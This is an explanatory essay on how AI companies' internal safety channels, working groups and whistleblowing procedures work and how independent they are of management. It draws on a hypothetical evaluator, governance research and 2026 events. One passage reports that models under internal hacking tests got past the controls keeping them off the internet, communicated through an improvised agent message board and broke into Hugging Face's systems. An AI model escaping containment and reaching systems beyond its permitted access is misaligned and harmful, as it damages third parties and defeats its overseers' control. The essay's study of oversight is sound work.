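# Internal channels for raising AI safety concerns, and how independent they are of formal whistleblowing procedures

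## What internal channels are and why AI companies have them

Companies that develop advanced AI systems employ people to find out what those systems can do and how they might cause harm. An internal channel is any way, with or without written rules, for staff to raise a concern inside such a company. Channels range from a conversation with a manager to a formal whistleblowing procedure, which is a written process for receiving, investigating and answering reports, with a stated ban on retaliation (dismissing, demoting or otherwise harming someone for raising a concern). Working groups, staff councils and committees fall between the two, and their members may answer to the same executives whose decisions they question.

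In a hypothetical case, an evaluator who tests AI models before release learns that a safety test ended early. The testing team was supposed to spend ten days finding out whether a new model would help someone break into computer networks. It stopped after four because the launch date was fixed, having found nothing alarming. The launch is a week away. No statute sets a minimum length for such a test, so the evaluator cannot point to a law that anyone has clearly broken. She thinks the missing six days matter, and she has to decide whom to tell.

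Her manager is the obvious person to tell first. He is the first link in the reporting line, the chain of managers that runs from an employee up to the chief executive, and he probably understands the test. But he may also be the person who stopped it, and he can act as a gatekeeper, someone with the power to keep a concern from going further. A working group lets her raise the concern without going through him. It is made up of staff from several teams, sits outside the reporting lines, and discusses, advises or escalates, though a smaller steering group may set its agenda, choose its members and decide what it passes on. A staff council is a group chosen by staff to represent them to management.

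Many companies also have a safety committee, a standing body of executives or directors that reviews or decides on safety matters such as model releases. It is the only internal body on her list that might be able to hold the launch. She could also use a hotline, a phone or web service that takes anonymous reports and is often run by a contractor. Hotlines are commonly the intake point for a formal whistleblowing procedure.

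Outside the company, she can go to the press or to a regulator, a public authority with legal power over some of the company's conduct. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) sorts disclosures by recipient into three levels: the employer, the government and the public. In this scheme, the manager, working group, council, committee and hotline are all at the employer level. A contractor may answer the hotline, but the report normally goes back to the company.

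Companies have their own reasons to want such channels. Understanding the risks of an AI system often takes close familiarity with it, so employees tend to notice problems first. A board of directors is unlikely to discover on its own that a test meant to last ten days lasted four. Wilson and colleagues argue that internal procedures also let a company correct a problem early, without the financial and reputational damage of a public disclosure. Early notice also gives a company the chance to hide the problem, which is why they add that staff need somewhere further to take their concerns if the company fails to respond.

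### Disagreement, escalation and reports of wrongdoing

The evaluator could use the same facts to raise a concern in three quite different ways, though people often speak of this as a single act.

She could disagree in a meeting, saying that four days is too short for a model this capable. A colleague might answer that the last few models showed their weaknesses in the first two days. This is an argument about judgement, so nobody has to give her a ruling, and she may lose fairly.

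She could escalate the risk for decision by asking someone with power over the launch to settle, before it happens, whether the remaining six days are necessary. Beyond a polite hearing, she now needs a person whose job is to decide, a deadline, and an answer, which may be no.

Or she could report wrongdoing. Suppose someone falsely wrote in the launch documents that the team had completed the full test. The company then has to find out who knew what, protect her while it investigates, and treat the person she has accused fairly.

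If a company treats an escalation as ordinary disagreement, it will thank the employee for her input and launch on schedule. If it investigates every technical disagreement, employees will soon stop voicing them. Companies' public statements tend to blur the distinction. In October 2026, OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, one of whom said it had fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interest. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI said, among other things, that safety and research debates happen there every day. That may well be true, and it is evidence that people at OpenAI voice disagreement, but it doesn't show whether a debate there can stop a launch.

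### Why ordinary whistleblowing fits badly

Whistleblowing law covers protected disclosures, which are reports that the law shields from retaliation because of their content, their recipient and the reporter's belief. According to Wilson and colleagues, US states with specific statutes typically require the report to concern an illegal act or a serious and specific risk to public health or safety, and the reporter needs reasonable cause to think the allegation true. The evaluator has trouble meeting nearly all of these conditions.

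Her first problem is that the conduct looks lawful. American aviation workers can refuse a task they reasonably believe would violate aviation regulations, but when Wilson and colleagues wrote in June 2025, the United States had no law specifically governing the development of dangerous AI. Newer state and EU laws have since filled part of that gap. In July 2024, OpenAI employees tried to get around it by filing a complaint under securities law. They argued in part that the company had misled investors by making public commitments on AI safety and not meeting them. Wilson and colleagues point out that this argument is weak because employees of a company that had made no commitments would have nothing to report, however dangerous its models were.

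Evidence is another obstacle, because it belongs to the company and few outsiders could understand it. To show that four days were too few, the evaluator would want the test design, the logs and perhaps the methods that came closest to making the model misbehave. Her confidentiality agreement probably covers all of it. Wilson and colleagues think that companies overstate the conflict with trade secrets, since a safety process's findings may not be secret even when the process is. She could tell a regulator "four days out of ten" without revealing much. But to learn whether the other six mattered, the regulator would need the technical material and someone able to judge it. Wilson and colleagues list a shortage of qualified technical staff among the reasons government agencies know so much less than the companies do.

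The hardest problem is that the harm is only predicted. If an engineer reports that a factory dumped solvent in a river, an inspector can go and look at the river. The evaluator is saying that the chance of a bad outcome is higher than it should be, and competent colleagues will estimate that chance differently. She knows before she speaks that a trouble-free launch would make her look like an alarmist, even though it would not prove her wrong, because a real risk does not always lead to harm.

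All this adds to the fear of retaliation. In an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI employee expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. A third thought that telling journalists anonymously might work best for urgent and significant concerns, but would prefer a more structured channel if one existed. These few quotations cannot show how common such views are, but they suggest that a channel can go unused because employees don't know about it or don't trust it.

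### The Right to Warn letter

Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) put much of this case to the companies in an open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier worked at Anthropic. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Six signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Nanda was the only one to sign by name while employed at one of the companies. This pattern is consistent with the fear of retaliation that the signatories described, though people stay anonymous for many reasons.

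The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how adequate their safeguards are, but have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Yet confidentiality agreements left those employees free to raise their concerns only with their employers, who might be the ones neglecting the problem. The signatories said ordinary whistleblower protection did not help because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

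They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks (non-disparagement clauses), nor punish such criticism by interfering with financial benefits in which the critic had already vested.
2. It would provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former staff could take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
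3. It would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those recipients and with the public, so long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It would not retaliate against staff who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

In the fourth principle, the signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, as described in the second principle, people should use it first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

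OpenAI responded that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had places for it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. A spokesperson said staff could talk to their managers, attend leadership office hours, put questions to the board, call an anonymous integrity hotline, and turn to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders. The spokesperson also defended confidentiality, saying unauthorised disclosures could help malicious actors, including countries that want to overtake the United States in AI. DeepMind and Anthropic did not respond to the magazine.

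That reply met only part of the second principle. Every route on OpenAI's list ended inside OpenAI, whereas the signatories had also asked for access to regulators and an independent body. They had asked for anonymity that an employee could verify too, but callers to a company hotline have to trust the company's assurance that it is anonymous. The two sides were closer on secrecy than they might appear, since the signatories had accepted limits to protect trade secrets and agreed that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. They disagreed about cases where an employee has used the internal routes and nothing has happened.

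### The events of 2026

Two years later, OpenAI had an escalation failure large enough for the public to see. In July 2026, while OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability, the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July and had the Safety and Security Committee oversee its review.

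According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed as early as late May that an AI agent was posting on an improvised message board, and had also seen cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders who handled it did not know that the message board existed or how much the traffic between agents mattered. The tests resumed, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face. The team in May had information that other people needed to make a decision, but no crime to report or policy to dispute. OpenAI counts weak escalation among the causes and says that its strengthened response plan includes clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Its post does not make clear whether the team told somebody who let the matter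 drop or told nobody, and those two failures would need different fixes.

Staff then began to speak in public. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the US government to support international work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. They did not ask any company to slow down at that moment (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

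On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives". Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher who had recently quit, said that nobody could oversee the models at the scale the companies were training them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026). Two safety researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, announced their departures from Google DeepMind within the following week, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026).

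Those who stayed did much of their talking outside official channels. A New York Times report in The Irish Times, based on accounts from a dozen employees at several companies, describes office messaging threads, encrypted chats and private dinners. One Anthropic employee wrote approvingly, "Jacob took the group chat public." Six of the dozen said workers were urging top executives to pause development. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers act together to hold a company to its safety commitments. Some employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

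The concerns had reached the executives, so a refusal to listen does not explain all this well. On the Saturday after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay saying that the industry must slow how fast it improves its models, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX soon backed him. According to the same report, the companies held back from slowing down because of planned stock market flotations, fear that an agreement among rivals would break antitrust law, and competition from China. President Trump called the alarm a "hoax".

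Coxon's objection went further than a complaint about access. Anthropic's case for staying in the race is that a less careful rival would otherwise go ahead. NDTV Profit's *'Gambling With Our Lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" and said a company should not settle the question unilaterally in its internal channels. If he is right, even a perfect channel would be the wrong place for that decision. The evaluator's question is smaller. Her company can decide by itself whether to run a test for six more days, and it can answer her before the launch.

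## The path of a concern and what independence means at each step

The evaluator's concern must go through several steps for her to get an answer before the launch. Someone must receive it, sort it, find out whether it is true, decide what to do, carry out the decision and tell her the result. If any step goes wrong, she needs a way to take the concern further. One manager might complete all the steps in an afternoon, or several offices might take months.

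Independence here means that the people whose decision an employee is questioning do not control what happens to her concern. They might control it openly, by writing the performance review of whoever handles it, or less visibly, by choosing which documents that person sees. A channel may be independent at one step and not at the next. For example, a contractor could run a perfectly anonymous hotline but forward every report, including one about a test that was cut short, to the executive who cut it short.

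### Seven steps

Intake begins when the evaluator tells someone, who could be her manager, a member of the working group, a staff council representative or a hotline operator. Any of them can talk her out of reporting, soften what she said, pass on her name or fail to write anything down. For intake to be independent, she must be able to choose a recipient who does not answer to whoever stopped the test, and she should leave with a dated copy of what she reported.

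The design of this step can change how many people come forward. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed workers at a large Bangladeshi garment manufacturer by phone. The trial covered 2,245 workers, according to a summary by the research centre J-PAL, *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*. In one version of the survey, the system automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so nobody who saw a complaint could be sure the worker had made it. Compared with asking directly, this raised reports of threatening behaviour by 45% from a base of 9.9%, physical harassment by 290% from 1.5%, and sexual harassment by 271% from 1.8%. The method suits a yes-or-no question put to thousands of people. It would do little to protect the evaluator, because only a handful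 of colleagues know how long the test ran and the details of her report would identify her.

Next, a manager, a compliance officer or the steering group sorts the concern, deciding whether to treat it as a disagreement, a risk to settle before launch or a report of wrongdoing, and who should handle it. The wrong label can leave the evaluator's concern without a deadline, so it can stall without anyone rejecting it. An independent sorter would work outside the launch team, apply written criteria and show her the label so she could contest it.

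The testing team's own manager, the legal department, internal auditors or an outside firm may investigate the concern. The investigator sets the scope, which can determine the result. For example, an investigator who asks whether the four days of testing found anything alarming will report that it didn't, and may not learn about the launch date without also asking why the team stopped. To be independent, an investigator needs access to logs and staff without the launch team's permission, enough skill to understand the logs, and a way for colleagues to talk confidentially.

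In March 2024, OpenAI returned its chief executive, Sam Altman, to the board after an investigation. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, which relays reporting by The Washington Post, employees had no way to share relevant information with the investigators confidentially. Without confidentiality, investigators are likely to hear mainly from people who don't mind management knowing they talked.

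Independence is hardest to achieve at the decision stage, because the people who can delay a launch are usually the ones who want it to happen. The head of product, the chief executive or a safety committee can order the six extra days, refuse them or postpone the decision, and with a week to go, postponing amounts to refusing. Ideally, whoever decides has no bonus or promotion that depends on the launch date. Otherwise, an executive could decide but give written reasons to someone who can overrule the decision.

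If the answer is yes, somebody still has to carry out the remedy by running the test. That will probably be the team that stopped it, which could restart with fewer machines or easier tasks and still truthfully report ten days of testing. A person outside the team should compare what the team did with what the decision-maker ordered, and be able to send the work back.

The evaluator may hear nothing about any of this. The person who answers her, often a manager or someone in human resources, may give reasons or only thank her. If she is only thanked, she can't tell whether her concern was considered and rejected or simply lost. She needs a written answer by a fixed date that gives the decision and the reasons for it, and the executive she criticised should not draft it.

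If the person who raised the concern gets a bad answer or none, she might escalate it to a safety committee, the board or a regulator. But a gatekeeper can keep her from reaching them, or send them a summary instead of her report. Independence at this step means that she can escalate without the consent of whoever turned her down, and that the board reads her report in her own words.

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed tried to bypass management with an open letter to the company's board members, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a reply from the company's research leaders, who cited an internal investigation. The oversight bodies may have examined the matter privately, but outsiders cannot tell from management's reply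 whether anyone independent of management did.

A concern can be lost on this path without anyone behaving especially badly. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious concern has a 90% chance of passing each of the six steps before escalation, regardless of what happened at the others. Its chance of passing all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

### What a steering group or an executive member controls

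A working group can receive the evaluator's concern, sort it and escalate it. Its steering group can influence each of those steps without ruling on the concern. An executive member, meaning a member who also manages the staff or projects under discussion, can do the same. He may have no formal role in running the group, but the other members know that he sets their budgets or approves their promotions.

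Researchers have studied the power to appoint members most closely on company boards. Shivdasani and Yermack, in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, found that firms appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or no such committee existed. Share prices also responded less well when these firms appointed an independent director. Seoyoung Kim, in a dissertation at Emory University, found a similar pattern in committee assignments. Directors with financial ties to the firm got substantially more committee work when the chief executive helped assign committee seats.

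Rules against this kind of involvement may not end it. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (2023) covers the period after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened US financial oversight in 2002. Its evidence is consistent with powerful chief executives still influencing appointments informally, including through social ties to the nominating committee. Under such executives, the more effective accounting experts were also less likely to chair the audit committee. These are correlations, and firms with powerful chief executives may differ in other ways. Still, they are a reason to ask who suggested the members of a working group as well as who formally appointed them. The power to remove members may matter even if nobody uses it, because members may not ask awkward questions if they expect to lose their seats for it.

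Controlling the agenda takes less effort. The steering group can put the evaluator's item at the end of a meeting that always overruns, or postpone it to next month, after the model is released. It can also limit what members know. If members read on a slide that testing found nothing alarming, but the launch team keeps the logs, they can't tell whether testing lasted four days or ten.

Even with the logs, the members might need staff and computing power to find out whether the missing days mattered. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which researched the long-term dangers of advanced AI. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power, according to Transformer. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that the company then disbanded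 the team and said it was redistributing the work. This was a research team and not a channel for concerns, but management can also deny a working group resources, or dissolve it and describe the change as spreading its work more widely.

Whether a concern enters the record can depend on how the minutes are written, which is easy to overlook. If the evaluator says, in front of the head of product, "I'd be more comfortable if we had the full ten days," the minutes could record an objection to the launch or a discussion of test duration. Both would be defensible, because people challenging a superior often avoid saying outright that he is wrong. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, an obstetrician who was in on the experiment made deliberate errors of judgement or breaches of professional conduct at five scripted moments. The researchers ran the simulation 13 times with 39 participants,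 and the lower-ranking ones relied mainly on indirect challenges. *Facing hierarchy* put eight senior trainees in a scenario where their supervisor's mistake endangered a mother and her foetus. One of their strategies was just to report the clinical information already available. A minute-taker who writes down only explicit objections would miss many of these challenges, even without intending to hide anything.

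The steering group usually decides how much of the minutes the board sees. When the evaluator's doubt reaches the board, it may be half a line in a quarterly summary, under a heading such as "testing improvements".

### What happened when audit committees became more independent

AI companies have too short a record for anyone to measure how these powers affect safety decisions. The closest large body of data is on audit committees, the board committees that oversee a company's financial reports and hear disputes between its managers and outside auditors. The comparison is imperfect, but an audit committee also has to weigh a technical doubt about something executives want to release on time.

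Klein (2002), in *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management*, measured companies' accruals, the gap between reported profit and cash received. The study compared them with what a statistical model predicted from each company's sales growth and its property and equipment. The unexplained difference is a rough sign that managers have manipulated the accounts. Klein found smaller differences where audit committees were more independent, and large increases where companies had reduced independence. The effect was most pronounced when outside directors were in the minority.

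In the working paper behind that article, which used data on 687 large US firms from the early 1990s, Klein (2000) found that a majority of outsiders on the committee was associated with less manipulation, but having only outsiders made no detectable further difference. In one version of the model, the coefficient for a majority was −0.39 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to abnormal accruals about a third smaller. The coefficient for a committee made up entirely of outsiders was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. In simpler models, however, the relation was no longer significant when Klein moved the cutoff from 50% to 40% or 60%. A jump at 50% is plausible because a majority can outvote the rest, but it could also be partly chance.

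A later rule change allowed a better test. In December 1999 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a requirement that listed companies have audit committees of at least three directors, all independent. Kim and Klein (2017), in *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes on Audit Committee*, studied 1,122 firms, of which only 40.8% already met the standard. They followed share prices around eight dates leading to the rule's approval, and compared changes in reporting quality at firms that had to reform their committees with changes at firms that did not. They found no gain in market value and no improvement in financial reporting. The earlier research they review is split. Several studies link fully independent committees to less fraud or fewer corrected accounts, and several others find no link. Companies in those studies had mostly chosen their own committees, which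 makes cause and effect hard to separate.

Hardly any of these committees had executives on them, so the studies don't show that executives on a committee do no harm. In Klein's earlier sample, current employees made up 1.4% of audit committee members, and the chief executive sat on the committee at about 2% of firms. The members who failed the test of independence were mostly former employees, relatives of the chief executive or people with business ties to the company. The studies therefore compare committees with few such members against committees with none. A working group that includes both the head of product and the evaluator is well outside that range.

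The formal test of independence also misses social ties. CPA Practice Advisor (2014) describes a study of about 2,000 US companies. At almost 40% of them, some audit committee members had social ties to the chief executive, such as belonging to the same club or charity board. At those companies, nearly half the committee members on average had such ties. They still counted as independent, which may help explain why a stricter formal standard changed so little.

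### The case for having executives there

A working group without executives may have nobody who can act on its conclusions. Suppose it agrees with the evaluator on Monday and writes a careful memo. The memo sits in the inbox of the head of product, who has heard none of the discussion and has a launch on Friday. If he had been in the meeting, he might have asked a couple of questions and ordered the extra days immediately. He would also have found it harder to claim later that nobody told him.

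Executives may also know relevant facts, such as that another team ran a similar test last month or that the launch will reach only a few customers at first. Kim and Klein treat the choice of committee members as a trade-off between independence, knowledge and time. They did not find a benefit from the 1999 rule, which is consistent with the view that some firms had already struck a sensible balance. About 2% of the firms in their sample, including Apple and Costco, used an exception to keep a member who was not independent, citing experience and expertise.

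But knowledge can also come from outside management. *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (Wang, Xie and Zhu, 2015) found that independent directors with experience in the company's industry significantly reduced earnings manipulation when they sat on the audit committee. For an AI company, the equivalent would be people who have run such tests elsewhere, or staff from teams with no stake in the launch.

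Executives' authority is harder to replace, but the group needs it mainly when deciding on a concern and fixing the problem. The evaluator has most to fear from that authority earlier, at intake and sorting. An executive can attend to decide an item without choosing the members, setting the agenda or editing the minutes. The risk that a group without executives will be ignored is a good reason to set a deadline by which a named executive must reply, but a much weaker reason to let that executive direct the group.

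### Speaking up when the boss is in the room

Including an executive in a working group helps only if people still speak up in front of them. In *To err is human. To speak up?*, Murphy reports on a study in which hospital residents were much less likely to speak up about unprofessional behaviour by a senior physician than by a nurse or a peer. That finding concerns the person whose conduct is in question rather than the listener, but an executive in a working group will often be both the listener and the person whose decision is under discussion. People may be even more reluctant to speak if the executive outranks their own manager. The website Business Psychology describes a belief among employees that raising a problem in front of their boss's superior is insubordinate, though it is weak evidence of how common the belief is.

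A superior's behavior makes a large difference to whether people speak up. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), researchers randomly assigned 55 medical students to assist an encouraging or discouraging senior surgeon at a simulated keyhole operation. The students had learned to burn tissue before cutting it. The surgeon encouraged one group, for example by telling them their opinion was important, and told the other to do as he said and save questions for next time. He then told each student to cut without burning. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) questioned him and did not cut, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group.

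The surgeon was present in both groups, so the trial doesn't show how many students would have spoken up in his absence. He did not control the students' future pay, yet five of the 28 he had encouraged still failed to stop an error they had just learned to avoid. The evaluator has more to lose than the students did, and her case is less clear-cut.

Wu and Paluck's *Having a voice in your group* reports a larger experiment, with 65 sewing groups (1,752 workers) at a Chinese clothing factory. Supervisors normally did the talking at a short morning meeting. Once a week for six weeks, 31 randomly chosen groups instead had a 20-minute discussion led by a research assistant, with the supervisor present but told not to speak. In the other 34 groups, a research assistant watched the usual meeting. Productivity was 10.6% higher in the discussion groups, and the gap lasted for nine weeks after the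 discussions ended. Twelve weeks after they ended, 15% of workers in the discussion groups had quit, compared with 23% in the other groups.

This suggests that an executive can attend a meeting without ruining it if someone else chairs and he keeps quiet. Productivity during the experiment was lower where supervisors interrupted and higher where they praised people for contributing, though these are correlations within the trial. But the research assistants steered conversation towards production, and nobody asked a supervisor to stop a profitable order.

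Workers in the discussion groups felt that the factory cared about and respected them more, but Wu and Paluck found no sign that they had learned more about their jobs. People can feel heard, and benefit from it, even when a meeting brings out no new information. A survey showing that staff like their working group would therefore be poor evidence that the group catches safety problems.

Managers can help staff feel safe speaking up before any group meets. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, a study of more than 500 teams at a global healthcare company, included a randomised trial of regular one-to-one meetings between managers and staff. When managers focused on employees' psychological needs, people felt safer voicing ideas. When managers focused on getting tasks done, the meetings helped only in teams where people already felt moderately safe. This is a reason to keep the evaluator's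 manager as one possible first contact, provided there are others.

### When two channels are really one

A company that worries about relying on any single channel can add another. Whether that helps depends on whether the channels are independent of each other, which is different from being independent of management. Two channels are independent of each other if a failure in one makes a failure in the other no more likely. For example, channels run by two vice-presidents who never confer would be independent of each other, although both belonged to management. If every channel instead ended with the same outside ombudsman, that person would be independent of management, but all the channels could fail at that point.

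Suppose, for illustration, that each of two fully separate channels has a 0.6 chance of carrying a serious concern through. Each then has a 0.4 chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.84.

Now suppose the channels share a gatekeeper, such as a vice-president who decides what reaches the safety committee. A concern gets through each channel's own step with chance 0.75 and past the gatekeeper with chance 0.8. Each channel alone still works with chance 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, but together they do worse than before. The concern gets through at least one of the two separate steps with chance 1 − (0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9375, but it must still pass the gatekeeper, which lowers the overall chance to 0.9375 × 0.8 = 0.75. In the extreme case, the separate steps never fail and the only obstacle is the gatekeeper, who lets a concern through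 with chance 0.6. The second channel then adds nothing, because the chance is 0.6 with either one channel or two.

Adding more channels that share a gatekeeper soon helps very little. With the gatekeeper at 0.8, a third channel raises the figure from 0.75 to about 0.79, and further channels can't raise it above 0.8. If there were only two channels but the second had its own independent gatekeeper, no more sympathetic than the first, the figure would return to 0.84.

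The calculation assumes that a shared gatekeeper gives the same verdict every time he hears the concern. A real gatekeeper might take the concern more seriously the second time, which would make the second channel more useful. But channels with separate gatekeepers can still fail together, for example because the same lawyers advise both or because the concern is hard to understand.

If the head of product steers the working group and also reads the hotline reports, the evaluator who reports to both is mostly telling the same person twice, even though she might reasonably think she has doubled her chances of being heard.

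## Working groups and staff councils

Microsoft was among the first large AI developers to set up a system of working groups. In 2017 it founded the Aether committee, short for "AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research". In the committee's early years, its members were senior staff from research, engineering and the legal department, who advised the company's top executives. Its working groups studied subjects such as fairness, reliability and safety, and one dealt with "sensitive uses", meaning sales or products that might do people serious harm. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who helped lead the committee, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales because of the committee's advice.

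If Horvitz is right, a body that can only advise may still change what a company sells. Aether probably had the executives' attention because senior people ran it, but the executives could decline its advice, and the company decided who sat on it and whether it continued. In 2019 Microsoft added an Office of Responsible AI to set internal rules and review sensitive cases. A permanent office has staff and a budget, which a part-time committee often lacks, but its employees still report to managers.

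Outsiders know far less about OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three dismissed safety researchers, included the council among the recipients of their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and told the recipients that they were responsible for overseeing safety at the company. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed when it founded the council, who sits on it, who chooses the members, whether any of them are executives, or whether anyone must respond to the council's advice.

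The letter is weak evidence that the council oversees safety independently. Its writers had worked at OpenAI and presumably knew whom to approach, but they addressed three bodies at once and did not say what each one does. The company replied with a public statement agreeing with their recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). If the council has replied separately, its reply has not become public.

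This matters more to an employee deciding where to take a concern than to outsiders. Suppose the evaluator's company had a council with a similar name. Before writing to it about the six missing days of testing, she would want to know whether the head of product is a member, whether her message would reach the other members unedited, and whether the council ever discusses individual launches. She might find this on an internal web page. If she can't, she would be giving her name to people whose interests she doesn't know. There is no well-known example from 2025 or 2026 of a leading AI developer naming the steering group of a safety working group, though such groups may exist without publicity.

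### Teams that OpenAI closed

Management can easily end an internal body, as the case of OpenAI's mission alignment team shows. Sam Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the new team. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded it, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist.

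How much the closure of OpenAI's mission alignment team mattered depends on what the team did, and accounts differ. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026) describes a team formed to keep the company's models safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. According to The Indian Express' *After superalignment and AGI Readiness, OpenAI shutters the mission alignment team*, OpenAI called it "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. Platformer, which broke the story, also describes the team's job as promoting the mission. OpenAI's description is therefore probably more accurate, and if so, the closure removed no check on any product. Employees might still have taken doubts about the mission to the team, but there is no sign that they did.

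*OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had folded its Preparedness team into other groups in August 2026, five months after hiring the team's leader from Anthropic. The team tested whether the company's own models could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. OpenAI called the closure a routine reorganisation, and in a sense it was, because management can reassign staff without a vote or a public explanation. The company had earlier disbanded its superalignment team after about a year, and its AGI Readiness team a few months after that. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

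These reorganisations may have had good reasons. A tester who works beside the people building a product can catch a problem while it is still easy to fix. But people spread across several departments no longer have a common head who can take their objections to the chief executive. If the evaluator's company merged her team into the product department, her manager might report to the person who set the launch date.

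The four teams that OpenAI closed all had managers, budgets and full-time staff. A working group usually has none of these, so it would be even easier to end. Nobody has to find its members new jobs, and the steering group can just stop scheduling meetings. To make this harder, a company could write into the group's charter that only the board may dissolve it.

### Petitions that executives signed, and petitions they ignored

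Staff who don't want to depend on a body that management can close may organise for themselves. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies circulated *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition asking the US government to support work on tools for a deliberate slowdown. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They also wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

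One version of the petition had 1,171 names. Korbak and colleagues put the number of signatories from OpenAI at 394, which would be about a third of that total. They also credit Jasmine Wang, one of the three dismissed researchers, with coining "pacing" in this sense.

Many of the signatories were the people employees would otherwise have appealed to. Besides Anthropic's chief executive, they included several of its co-founders, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, also lists Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, and Achiam, by then its former head of mission alignment, as prominent signatories.

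Anthropic publicly supported the petition. OpenAI said it agreed that AI development might need pacing and hoped to contribute to government-led work (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*), and Meta declined to comment.

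It is hard to tell how much of this the petition caused. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in a week earlier would alone have made a slowdown easier to discuss. Anthropic had said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI work. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had already called for an international body to set standards for the most advanced models. The petition may have helped by showing thousands of employees that their colleagues and superiors shared a worry they had kept fairly quiet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave roughly that reason for signing, and said he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

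The petition made no demands of companies, so a company could endorse it without changing a launch date, and employees could sign alongside their chief executive without opposing management. This probably made signing safer, but it also makes the number of signatures weak evidence of how many employees would have signed a demand their management opposed.

Google DeepMind staff have petitioned in this way over military uses of their work. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), one employee said that hundreds of colleagues had signed each of two petitions and that the company had ignored both. The employee also said that when staff raised the matter at company-wide meetings, they got "non-answers" written by the communications team. More than 600 Google employees opposed an agreement to let the US Department of Defense use the company's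 AI for classified work, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, but the agreement went ahead.

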